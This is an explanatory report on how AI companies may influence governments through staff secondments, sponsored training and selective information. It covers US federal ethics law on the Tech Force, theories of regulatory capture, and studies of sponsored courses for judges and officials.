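The American scheme recruits from AI companies more openly. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal workforce, launched the US Tech Force in 2025, mainly to hire early-career engineers. OPM also wants more than 100 managers from partner companies. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* reports that there are more than 20 partners, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. Before this recruitment, the administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of federal jobs.

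The managers take unpaid leave from their companies for one or two years and draw a government salary. They formally remain company employees, and most have part of their company pay in restricted stock units. These are promises of shares that the company hands over in instalments, or "vests", as long as the person stays. Someone who resigns normally loses the remaining instalments. OPM wanted managers to keep their stock units because few would join if they had to give up that much money.

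Section 209 of Title 18 of the US Code forbids federal employees to accept pay from anyone else for their government work, and both the payer and the recipient can go to prison. The British arrangement, in which a company keeps paying a secondee's salary, would therefore usually be illegal for an ordinary federal employee. The law has exceptions, including one for certain temporary officials who take no government salary. In 1986 the Justice Department considered an exchange programme of that kind, in which companies nominated and paid people for one-year terms.

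In March 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, approved OPM's plan in general terms. Its *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) uses the example of a hypothetical Company A, a large, publicly traded technology company. In December 2024 the company awards an employee shares that vest every three months for three years, and in January 2026 the employee begins a year in government.

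If the award was 12,000 shares, the employee would receive 1,000 each quarter. They would have received 4,000 by January 2026, and would receive another 4,000 while working for the government and the last 4,000 after returning to the company. The legal question is whether the 4,000 shares received while working for the government are payment for that work. Under earlier opinions, they are only if there is "an intentional, direct link" between the money and the government job. The office uses six factors to judge whether that link exists.

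| Factor | How it applies to Company A |
|---|---|
| Dealings between the agency and the company | The company has a contract with the agency, but probably not a large one for either side |
| The employee's power to help the company | The employee works on technical projects, makes no policy, and stays out of matters affecting the company |
| What the company says it intends | It confirms that the shares are not payment for government work |
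| Signs of some other motive | The shares reward past work and encourage the employee to stay with the company |
| Whether people outside government get the same | Employees on other kinds of leave also keep their shares |
| Whether the payment depends on government work | The company set the number of shares and the dates in 2024 |

A company can nominate its own staff for the Tech Force and offer special leave for public service. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employee could keep all the shares. This is a reasonable reading of section 209, since the employee would have received the same shares while on leave for illness or to look after a baby.

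The approval has limits. Awarding shares to an employee during their government service could break the law, as could making a discretionary award shortly before or after the company nominates them. The office advised companies to make any discretionary awards before choosing whom to nominate. Employees on government leave must not get better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave, so giving a year of health insurance only to those in public service might be a problem. A contract that is large for either the agency or the company would also count against the arrangement.

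The opinion does not consider executives' pay or the particular problems of start-ups. These omissions matter because OpenAI and Anduril had no publicly traded shares when the office wrote the opinion. Its reasoning extends to companies in a similar position to Company A, and OpenAI may well qualify because it is a large employer with standard pay packages. But OpenAI's lawyers would have to check its leave policy and share awards against the six factors, because the opinion does not assess any real company.

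### What recusal has to cover

Keeping the shares creates a different problem, because the employee gains from every government decision that raises their price. In the example, the employee is still waiting for 8,000 shares in January 2026. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes a court's observation that such awards "align the employees' financial incentives with those of the company". This is a good reason to believe Company A is paying for loyalty to itself rather than for government work, and it is also why the employee shouldn't take part in decisions about Company A.

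Section 208 of the same title addresses this danger by making it a crime for federal employees to take part in a matter in which they or their outside employer has a financial interest. The usual remedy is recusal, which means staying out of the matter entirely and not even giving advice on it. The Office of Legal Counsel did not examine whether recusal would work in the Tech Force. At OPM's request, it assumed that members would step aside from anything affecting their company.

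A manager on leave from Microsoft clearly cannot help an agency decide whether to renew a Microsoft contract. The case is harder if the agency is choosing between two of Microsoft's competitors, because the winner may later take business from Microsoft. It is also harder if the manager's employer is Nvidia, whose chips run many companies' AI models. Section 208 covers decisions about a particular contract or investigation, and rules aimed at a narrow industry, but generally not broad policies that affect many kinds of people and businesses. So a manager could have to stay out of a small purchase of AI software but still be allowed to work on AI advice for the whole government.

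Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that this is "where the danger is". One of the Tech Force's tasks is to help agencies adopt AI, and Painter said the Bush administration would not have let someone advise on AI while holding AI shares. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still answer to another employer. She wants them to resign from their companies first.

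OPM replies that deferred pay is so common that making recruits give it up would be "unworkable", because almost nobody would come. It adds that recruits earned their shares through work in earlier years. Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different laws. OPM has an answer to the charge that companies are paying for government work, but a manager's past work has no bearing on whether they should advise an agency on a product their company sells.

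OPM plans to place Tech Force members at GS-14, a fairly senior civil service grade, on separate technical projects rather than in policymaking jobs. If agencies follow that plan, the managers will have less chance to influence regulation than a British fellow helping to design the AI Growth Lab. They could still affect it indirectly, because recusal keeps someone out of a decision but does not stop colleagues from asking them informally how worried to be about a new model.

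British fellows have less specific rules. DSIT tells applicants that secondments count as civil service recruitment and that fellows must follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity and objectivity. Its FAQ for applicants does not cover what happens when a team's work affects a fellow's employer. Managers may handle such cases well, but outsiders cannot check.

### What the public record leaves out

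Nobody outside government can say how many AI company employees work in it. DSIT promised to publish fellows' names, job titles and main affiliations so that the public could see where it gets scientific advice, but only with each fellow's permission, which its privacy notice calls "entirely optional". An employee of an AI developer could decline, spend a year on the copyright team, and never appear on the list. DSIT would still know who employed them, because applicants must name their employer.

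openDemocracy found secondments partly through LinkedIn, an online profile and a party's declaration of donations. Secondees who keep no public profile, or describe their work vaguely, are harder to find. Even in the known cases, the public does not have the papers that would show what a secondee wrote, which meetings they attended or when they recused themselves. Without those papers, the public cannot tell whether a secondee corrected a technical mistake or softened a rule. A public register of secondees with their employers, teams and recusals would provide much of the missing information.

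In March 2026, as the US Tech Force was starting, it was unclear how many people would join on leave from their companies. OPM said only that the arrangement would mostly apply to managers. How much recusal restricts each of them depends on what their agency buys and regulates.

Freedom of information requests have not settled the matter in Britain. In 2025 someone asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and can fine AI companies, how many secondees it had taken from technology and AI companies since 5 July 2024, the day Labour took office. The ICO (2025) recorded the outcome as "Information not held". This could mean it had taken no such secondees or had not counted them.

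## How could training change what an official counts as a risk?

Suppose an investigator comes back from an AI company's course less worried that chatbots will help people make weapons. The course may have taught them something true about how well the safeguards work. It may also have shown them only the tests that went well, or led them to think highly of the engineers who taught it. The investigator might not know which of these happened, and an outsider who saw only their later decisions would find it even harder to tell.

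A course can also change what an official's office does without changing the official's beliefs. In practice, an office deals with a risk when it has staff working on it and a way to test for it, and a company can help with both. Most theories about how this happens come from research on banks, environmental rules and Congress, so applying them to AI courses takes some guesswork.

### Trust in the teacher

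The law professor James Kwak wanted to explain why American financial regulators so often took the banks' side before the 2008 crisis, even without bribery. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) argues that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social circle.

Experiments support the idea that group membership and status influence people, though none of those Kwak describes tested regulators. When researchers sort people into groups at random, or for a trivial reason, people tend to give more money to members of their own group and to trust them more. Trainee officers in the Swiss military who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In another experiment, some participants received a "star", supposedly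 for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other participants then offered them more money.

Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. A company executive introduced himself to someone he thought was on the bureau's team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's regulator.

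An AI course could have a similar effect. An official might spend time with a company's engineers, find them clever and likeable, and perhaps stay in touch. If the company and a critic disagree months later about whether a flaw is serious, and the evidence is unclear, the official may give the engineers' opinion more weight than their evidence deserves. This could happen even if the course never mentioned the flaw, because the course made the official trust the company more. The effect should be stronger after a long secondment than after a one-hour webinar. It should also be stronger where people find it hard to learn for themselves, which is where Kwak says status matters most, and few officials can run their own tests on a frontier model.

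Training could also change how officials see their own job. A bank regulator who sees the job as keeping markets efficient will favour different policies from one who sees it as defending ordinary customers, even if both want those customers to be better off. Similarly, an official whose course treated them as a champion of AI adoption might come to see a safety complaint as an obstacle to their work.

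### Too much information

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how companies can influence regulators through the volume of information they submit. US agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and commenters don't have to be brief. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can send long technical submissions, then follow up with meetings, letters and petitions. Groups with less money can't keep up and drop out. The agency then hears mostly from companies, and the rule may shift in their favor. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

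Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to capture. But they counted citations in formal comments, so their result doesn't cover the phone calls and private meetings that Wagner also had in mind, or training.

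A good course might protect officials from this problem, because someone who understands AI testing can find the few pages that matter in a long submission. But it could also make the debate more technical, which would help the company. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared debating them there to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert at a British think tank worried that many groups with a stake in AI policy lose their say when it becomes a specialist subject. Officials who have learned to discuss risk in terms of test scores may take a charity's account of harm to families less seriously, even if it is accurate.

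### Help with work that officials already want to do

Lobbyists in Congress spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if their aim is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists are instead subsidizing their allies' work. They provide research, drafting help and political intelligence, which let legislators do more of what they already wanted to do without changing their opinions.

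Imagine two aides who each work 40 hours a week. One spends 10 of those hours on AI, and the other spends 30. A company's briefing saves each of them four hours of reading. The model assumes they divide the saved time as they divide the rest of their week, so the first aide spends one more hour on AI and the second spends three more. A company that wants more work on AI should therefore help the second aide, who already considers it a priority.

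Hall and Deardorff think most of this help works like a matching grant, which the recipient gets only by contributing something too. For example, a lobbyist might suggest a good amendment, but an aide has to set aside other work to develop it. The office then does more on the lobbyist's issue and may do less on everything else.

Something similar could happen in a government testing team. Suppose its staff consider cyberattacks and harm to children equally serious. A company offers free software for cyber tests and a course on how to use it, but nothing on child safety. Cyber tests now take less effort, so the team runs more of them and spends less time on child safety. Its published results would then be mostly about cyberattacks, even though its staff still considered the two dangers equally serious.

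Hall and Deardorff's model is about legislators, who can choose their causes more freely than a regulator with legal duties can. They expect public interest groups, like companies, to help like-minded legislators, so a safety charity's free course could also shift an agency's priorities. Officials may invite the help themselves. In *Strategic Legislative Subsidies*, Ellis and Groll model policymakers who induce lobbyists to provide it.

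### Favours and default settings

A free course is also a favour, and people often feel they should return favours even when nobody has proposed a deal. An official who has had weeks of personal coaching from a company may feel awkward about sending it a hostile demand for documents. They might still believe that its product is dangerous but take longer to act. Kwak cites experiments in which people were more willing to return favours to members of their own group, so gratitude and trust could reinforce each other.

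The sense of obligation probably depends on who benefits. Individual coaching or an invitation to speak at a prestigious event is a more personal gift than a software discount for the agency or a webinar open to thousands. An academic told Wei and colleagues that opportunities of this kind, which raise an official's standing, can be too small for ethics rules to cover.

Toolkits work differently, because they leave officials with fewer choices to make. Suppose a company gives an agency a template for reviewing AI systems, with ready-made tests for eight harms but none for discrimination in hiring. To add it, an official has to find a test, decide what counts as passing and explain the change to a manager. Most busy officials will probably keep the original eight. After a few years the agency has hundreds of reviews with no finding about discrimination in hiring, and a new minister may conclude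 that there is little of it.

A template written by a government would have the same effect, but a company has a reason to leave out the harms on which its product performs badly. Some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about companies setting default standards and choosing the measures of harm. One researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as the main test of ethics, when "it's not a sliver of the problems being created".

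### When officials simply learn

The simplest reason an official might change their mind is that they learned something. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will misjudge which mistakes it can make. A course that corrects that belief might leave them less worried about some harms and more worried about others. It might also bring them closer to the company's position because the company is right.

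Wei and colleagues accept that industry can give regulators technical knowledge they need. But it is hard to tell whether officials have learned something useful or been swayed by industry. The former congressional staffer in their study said that more technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes makes the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That may be because experts see that some strict proposals wouldn't work, but if industry pays for their posts, they may also bring its assumptions with them.

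In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), Kwak says the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology", meaning regulators' own views about the world. In another post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), Kwak concedes that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Kwak still takes cultural capture seriously because rules against bribery do nothing about other kinds of influence.

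The explanations do lead to different predictions, so a careful comparison could separate some of them.

| Explanation | What changes | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural capture | Whom the official trusts | The same lesson has less effect when an independent teacher gives it |
| Information overload | Who can keep up with the debate | Poorer groups drop out as the material grows, even if officials' views stay the same |
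| Selective information | Which evidence the official has seen | The effect fades once the official sees all the results |
| Subsidy | How the office spends its time | Work on the company's topic falls when the help stops |
| Reciprocity | How hard the official presses the company | A course on an unrelated subject has a similar effect, unless officials don't know who paid |
| Default settings | Which tests the office runs | A different ready-made list leads to different tests, whoever supplied it |
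| Learning | How accurate the official's beliefs are | Officials get better at predicting how AI systems behave, and their worries move in both directions |

Several of these could happen in the same course. For example, an official might learn a good deal about AI and also come to trust the company too much.

### How true statements can mislead

Selective information can do a lot of damage even when every statement is true. Suppose an AI system has been through ten tests, each of which independently flags a problem with probability 0.6 if the system is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe. Five tests flagged a problem and five came back clean. An official who initially thinks there is a 50% chance the system is unsafe attends a course where the company presents only the five clean results.

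A clean result has a probability of 0.4 if the system is unsafe and 0.8 if it is safe, so each one halves the odds that it is unsafe. Five of them take the odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 32, which is a probability of about 3%. Each flagged problem triples the odds, because 0.6 is three times 0.2. The full set of ten results therefore gives odds of

3⁵ ÷ 2⁵ = 243 ÷ 32 ≈ 7.6 to 1,

or a probability of 88%. The official leaves the course almost sure that the system is safe, when the full evidence suggests that it probably isn't. Every statement in the course was true. The official's mistake was to take the five results at face value, as if nobody had selected them.

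Real tests often overlap, so the official would usually learn less than this from five clean results or five flagged ones. Both figures would then be closer to 50%, but the company could still push the official toward the wrong conclusion.

Economists who study disclosure reply that an official who knows ten tests exist should ask why the company showed only five. A company with ten clean results would show all ten, since nothing would make it look safer. A company with nine would show all nine, because showing eight would suggest two problems instead of one. The same reasoning applies to every smaller number, so an official who sees five clean results should assume that the other five tests flagged a problem. That brings the probability back to 88%, and the company gains nothing by hiding the bad results.

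This works only if the official knows how many tests there were. Suppose they think it equally likely that the company ran five tests or ten, and they know it shows only clean results. Five clean results could then be five out of five or five out of ten. An unsafe system would produce exactly five clean results with probability 0.01 if there were five tests and 0.20 if there were ten, averaging about 0.105. For a safe system, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.03, averaging about 0.177. The official should therefore put the chance that the system is unsafe at 0.105 ÷ (0.105 + 0.177), or 37%. Even a suspicious official who reasons perfectly ends up far below 88%, just because they don't know how many tests the company ran.

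Officials are often in this position with AI companies, which run internal tests they don't publish. The reply can also fail for other reasons. A company may have a good reason to withhold a result, for example because the details of a biology test would help an attacker, so the official can't treat every gap as bad news. The company may also have avoided a test it expected to go badly, so there is no result to withhold. An official who trusts the teacher may never wonder what is missing.

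It is harder to notice that a company has left out a whole kind of harm than that it has left out a test result. Someone who knows there were ten tests can notice that five are missing, but nobody knows how long a complete list of AI's possible harms would be. A course on AI risk that covers cyberattacks and biological weapons in depth could seem thorough to an official who has never thought about police surveillance.

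### What AI policy experts and news reports add

Wei and colleagues carried out 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most of the experts worked at universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

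| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and similar direct contact | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or sharing it selectively | 9 |
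| Cultural capture through status | Policymakers deferring to people with prestige or technical standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing journalists and what they publish | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Giving money or favours to officials or their campaigns | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending more material than officials can assess | 1 |

These experts worried far more often about which problems officials consider than about officials having too much to read. Status came up in seven interviews, but no expert in those interviews suggested that regulators see themselves as part of the AI industry, as Kwak believes happened in finance. Most of the experts also didn't think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The interviews took place before most of the access deals and courses that companies now offer, and before anyone was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI in the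 US, Britain or the EU, so some of these experts might answer differently today.

The counts show the number of interviews in which a channel came up as important, but not how much that channel changed any policy. Training isn't a separate channel in the study and comes up mainly when the British expert mentions workshops and presentations as a way for industry to "frame the question" of which AI harms matter most. This is similar to the worry about company courses, but it is one expert's example, and the researchers didn't compare officials who attended a workshop with those who didn't.

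Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles. They had collected 25 of the articles through their own discussions, and took the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They found 249 instances, and the most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and ways of avoiding or breaking existing laws.

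None of the 27 mechanisms is the training of officials. The closest are private meetings with regulators, funding for research and education outside the company, and governments adopting industry's framing of an issue. Training could lead to the last of these. The researchers count a case as this mechanism when officials repeat industry's position and ignore or play down others. But a news report will rarely show whether an official ignored the other arguments or considered them and found them weak.

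Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments used to justify industry influence. One was that lawmakers don't understand the technology, which is also the main argument for training them. This argument can be true even when it serves a company's interests, and it often is true in agencies that can't afford AI specialists.

The totals depend heavily on which articles were chosen and on the readers' judgement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves, but in only 3% of those from Reuters. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a final list. Birhane and colleagues say they were not trying to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it.

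News coverage is also unlikely to show the effects of training. Reporters write about summits, lawsuits and ministers who take jobs in industry, but rarely about webinars for civil servants. If two officials stopped asking about a particular harm after attending one, a reporter would probably never hear about it, and neither would most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

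## Do sponsored courses change how judges and officials decide?

Judges are easier to study than most officials because they sign and publish their decisions and often stay in the job for decades, so researchers can compare a judge's rulings before and after a course. The best-known course is the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998 with money from large companies and taught almost half of US federal judges. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, found that judges who had taken it used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. Nobody appears to have studied officials who oversee AI companies in this way, so it matters whether the finding about judges is sound and what caused the change.

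### What the Manne programme taught, and who paid

Henry Manne was a leading figure in law and economics, a school of thought that evaluates legal rules by their costs and benefits. On this view, a factory is negligent if it leaves out a safety device that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. Manne's courses for judges lasted two weeks, or three in the early years. The organisers paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel and invited their families, but the judges had to work hard. One early class met six days a week from nine in the morning, sometimes until ten at night.

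Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations, according to the study's full manuscript, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024). In 1980 The Washington Post reported 105 corporate contributors and observed that at least one of them almost always had a case before a federal judge somewhere. The donors included Exxon, General Motors and Pfizer. Manne later recalled asking eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, which all eleven paid, and tying the request "heavily to antitrust", the law against monopolies and price-fixing.

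The course the companies paid for mostly covered standard topics such as supply and demand, property rights and basic statistics, and was not crude propaganda. The lecturers included Paul Samuelson, a liberal, as well as Milton Friedman. But the teaching was less balanced than this lineup suggests. George Priest, who taught on the course regularly, recalled that Manne gave the liberal economists unfamiliar topics, and added that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous".

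A lecture by the economist Armen Alchian, quoted in Fortune magazine in 1979, gives an idea of the conservative teaching. Alchian imagined a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles, and said he would refuse to crush it. Cleaner air would raise rents, he reasoned, so poor Black tenants would pay $20 more a month. This is a real cost that a judge might never have considered, but the quoted passage doesn't mention the harm smog did to the same tenants' lungs.

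Many judges loved the course, including Democratic appointees such as Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Robert Carter, a district judge and self-described "social progressive", thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he still came away weighing the cost of a social good against the gain. Kwak's theory of cultural capture emphasises a sense of kinship, yet Carter took on the economists' way of thinking even though he clearly didn't see them as part of his own group.

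### How the researchers separated the course from the judges who chose it

Judges who already liked free markets may have been keener to attend, and Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to go, so simply comparing judges who attended with those who didn't would be misleading. Ash and colleagues compared only judges who attended, using the fact that they went in different years.

For example, suppose a judge votes against agencies in 50% of cases before the course and 65% afterwards. Over the same years, a colleague on the same court who is still waiting for a place goes from 50% to 54%. A change in the law or in the agencies' behaviour probably explains the colleague's 4-point rise and would have affected the first judge too, which leaves 11 points as the estimated effect of the course. The researchers made this kind of comparison across hundreds of judges, and also used colleagues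 who had already attended as a comparison group.

Courts assign most cases to judges at random, so trained judges shouldn't have received an unusual mix of cases. The researchers checked and found that attending a course didn't make a judge more likely to sit on economic cases.

From 1977 until the late 1980s, the course had more applicants than places and admitted them first come, first served, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on luck. A judge's party predicted whether they attended, but not when. The timing matters most because, if judges had signed up just as they were turning against regulation, the course would appear to have caused a change that was already under way.

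This method can only measure effects over a few years, because the comparison group eventually takes the course too. It also can't show how judges who never wanted to attend would have reacted to it.

| Outcome | Estimated change in the years just after the course | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | Up 0.36 standard deviations | 5,267 opinions |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 percentage points | 2,639 votes |
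| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 30 percentage points | 800 votes |
| Conservative votes in other cases | Up 6 points, indistinguishable from zero | 2,401 votes |
| Convicted defendants sent to prison | Up 6 percentage points | 70,784 sentences |

To measure economic language, the researchers used software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They scored each opinion by how close its wording was to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs". The increase was largest before 1987, at about half a standard deviation, when these ideas were still new to most judges. Statistical vocabulary didn't increase and may have fallen. The judges seem to have picked up economists' concepts but not their methods for testing claims.

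The sentencing result is surprising, because the course didn't emphasise criminal law and economics doesn't clearly support either more or less use of prison. Deterrence theory favours harsh penalties when criminals are unlikely to be caught, but prison is expensive and stops people from working. The sponsors also had little to gain from sending more people to prison. If the result is right, judges learned a general way of thinking and applied it to cases where the sponsors hadn't asked them to use it.

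### How strong is the evidence that the course caused the change?

The most important weakness is in the result for votes against agencies. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already moving against agencies in the three years before they attended. Ash and colleagues show that several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, remove this earlier trend but not the jump after the course. Still, they acknowledge that the course may have reinforced a conservative shift already under way in some judges.

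The results also depend on the comparison group. When the researchers add judges who never attended, the effects on economic language and on conservative voting in economic cases disappear. They argue that these judges make a poor comparison because their decisions followed a different trend, perhaps because younger judges had already learned economics at law school. This is plausible and the data support it, but it means accepting the researchers' judgement about whom to leave out. The effect on votes against agencies falls from 16 points to 10 but remains statistically significant. The rise in prison sentences also persists.

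Another choice in the main estimates is to give every judge equal weight in each year, so a judge who cast two votes on labour and environmental agencies counts as much as one who cast twenty. If every vote counts equally instead, the effect on votes against agencies is no longer clear. The effect remains when the researchers limit only the most extreme weights, so a handful of unusual judges can't fully explain it.

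The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In the manuscript's summary statistics, judges voted against the labour and environmental agencies 87% of the time, so a rise of 16 points would take them past 100%. These figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the estimate is a change relative to colleagues and the judges who attended started from a slightly lower rate, but they suggest the true effect is smaller than estimated.

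The claim that the programme "could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism" needs more caution. The 10% comes from multiplying a 5-point effect on conservative voting by the 40% of circuit judges who attended, which gives 2 points of an overall 20-point rise. But the 5-point figure is the study's long-run estimate, and its margin of error runs from about −9 to +19 points, so the programme's share of the rise could be zero or several times 10%. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2021) puts the share at up to 30%, citing an earlier version of the study.

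Later versions of the work give less support to two other findings. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) reported that judges used more economic language after working with colleagues who had taken the course, but the 2024 manuscript finds little evidence of this. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) reported that trained judges favoured laxer enforcement in antitrust cases. The published abstract omits this finding, and the main analysis in the 2024 manuscript uses only about 100 antitrust cases, with mostly unclear results. So there is no good evidence that the course delivered what companies might have hoped for in antitrust, the area of law that Manne emphasised when asking them for money.

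The course probably made some judges more likely to rule against labour and environmental agencies for at least a few years. Most of the tests point in that direction, and the effect fits what the course taught, but its exact size is much less certain.

It is also unclear which part of the experience was responsible. The organisers continued to send judges material and invite them to events, including advanced courses. Republican appointees who attended became more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. A judge whose votes changed three years later might have been influenced by the lectures, by new friends or by a law clerk those friends recommended. An AI company that invites officials to a course and then keeps them in an online community would similarly be combining teaching with continued contact.

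Even a perfect estimate of the programme's effect wouldn't show that corporate money biased the teaching, because there was no version of the course without corporate sponsors to compare it with. Judges might have changed just as much if Congress had paid for the same lectures. Ash and colleagues think the course persuaded judges because economics is a rigorous subject that limits what a teacher can claim. They argue that sceptical professionals would have seen through obviously slanted material.

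But sponsors can influence officials by choosing which subject is taught, even if no lecture is slanted. Without corporate money, far fewer judges would have spent two weeks studying the costs of regulation. No one offered half the judiciary a similar two-week seaside course on workplace injuries or the health effects of pollution. If someone had, and judges had responded as they did to economics, their votes might have moved the other way.

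### What happens when nobody in industry is paying?

Randomised trials show more clearly whether teaching changes decisions, because chance determines who gets taught. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues worked with a government academy that trains new recruits to the senior civil service, whom the researchers call deputy ministers. About 200 of 15,000 applicants pass the entrance exam each year. Of the 213 recruits in the cohort, 190 took part.

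In October 2020 each official chose between *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to methods for telling cause from correlation, and *Mindsight*, a self-help book. A lottery then decided which book they got, with a 60% chance of Mastering 'Metrics for those who had chosen it and an 85% chance of Mindsight for those who had chosen that. The researchers could then compare officials who had wanted the same book but received different ones, so the results would not be skewed by keener officials choosing *Mastering 'Metrics*.

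Both groups did the same amount of work. They wrote a summary of their book and an essay on how they would apply it in their job, then watched a lecture by one of its authors and discussed it. The best essays won prizes, and the workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements.

About six months after the books were assigned, the officials had to choose between paying for computer labs in a town's schools and giving its pupils deworming treatment. The researchers then showed them a summary of a randomised trial which had found that deworming raised hourly earnings by 13% up to 20 years later. Among officials who had studied causal methods, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. It didn't change in the self-help group. The officials are unlikely to have switched to please the researchers, who had recommended the computer labs to everyone "given IT is the future".

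The officials who changed their choice were those who had expected deworming to do less than the trial found, which suggests that they were responding to the evidence itself. The training also raised how much public money officials would spend on a randomised trial by 300%, and halved what they would pay for a study that only showed a correlation. Their scores in the academy's own exams on research methods and public policy improved by 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations.

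Answers in an exercise are different from decisions at work. In slides presented in January 2023, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) reported on the officials' real budget recommendations a year after the training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by a randomised trial, and recommended three times as much money for them. Recommendations for policies without such evidence did not change. The researchers had also begun a second trial with 230 tax officers, but hadn't yet analysed it.

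A much shorter lesson changed policy in Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to see the findings of policy research, and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They gave more weight to larger studies, but no weight to whether a study came from a rich or a poor country.

In the other experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. According to Columbia Business School, the lesson was a presentation at a national convention, followed by a printed summary. The school reports that use of the letters was 33% higher 15 to 24 months later among officials who attended. The two figures are consistent if about 30% of municipalities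 would have used the letters anyway. Reminder letters are simple and bring in money, so mayors were probably easier to persuade than they would be about a policy that cost a lot or annoyed a powerful employer.

Many evaluations of training don't measure whether it changes decisions. *Training Minds, Shaping Policies* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a randomised trial of an online course in behavioural economics for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. Some participants took a seven-question test before the course, and others took the same test afterwards. Those tested afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher. That is a large gain, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a different decision at work. An AI company could report a similar result for its own course, and the public would still learn little about the company's influence.

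The Pakistani and Brazilian trials show that teaching can change what officials do, at least when the advice is clear and fairly cheap to follow. They don't show that sponsorship biases officials, because no company had an obvious stake in deworming or reminder letters. If anything, they make the Manne result more believable. If one presentation can change a city's tax letters, two weeks of intensive teaching could plausibly change a judge's votes.

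The Pakistani trial also suggests how a sponsor could exploit good teaching. The officials learned to trust one kind of evidence more and another less, then responded strongly when the researchers showed them a favourable study of the kind they now trusted. The researchers had no reason to mislead them, but if a company taught the same lesson and then showed officials a selection of favourable tests, the training might make them easier to mislead.

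### Two cases from technology companies

The closest parallel to Manne's programme in the technology industry is the Global Antitrust Institute at George Mason University, which now also houses the centre that ran Manne's courses. The institute has taught competition officials and judges from many countries, and The New York Times reported in 2020 that its funders included Google, Amazon and Qualcomm. Competition officials can investigate companies like these, fine them and block their mergers.

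The institute taught the economics of competition law, including how to judge a merger and how to tell tough competition from abuse. Like the Manne programme, it was wary of intervention, holding that an authority should act when there is good evidence that consumers are worse off and shouldn't punish a company just for being large. The defence is also much the same as for Manne's course, that academics are teaching a respectable body of economics to professionals who can make up their own minds. Smaller authorities may also have few economists of their own.

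There seems to be no study of how officials decided cases before and after they attended, so any effect on enforcement is inferred from the funding and the curriculum. Competition authorities in Europe and Asia fined Google heavily while the institute was teaching, so the teaching didn't stop enforcement. But they might have brought more cases, or different ones, if their officials had learned the subject elsewhere. The Manne study is little help here because it could use so few antitrust cases.

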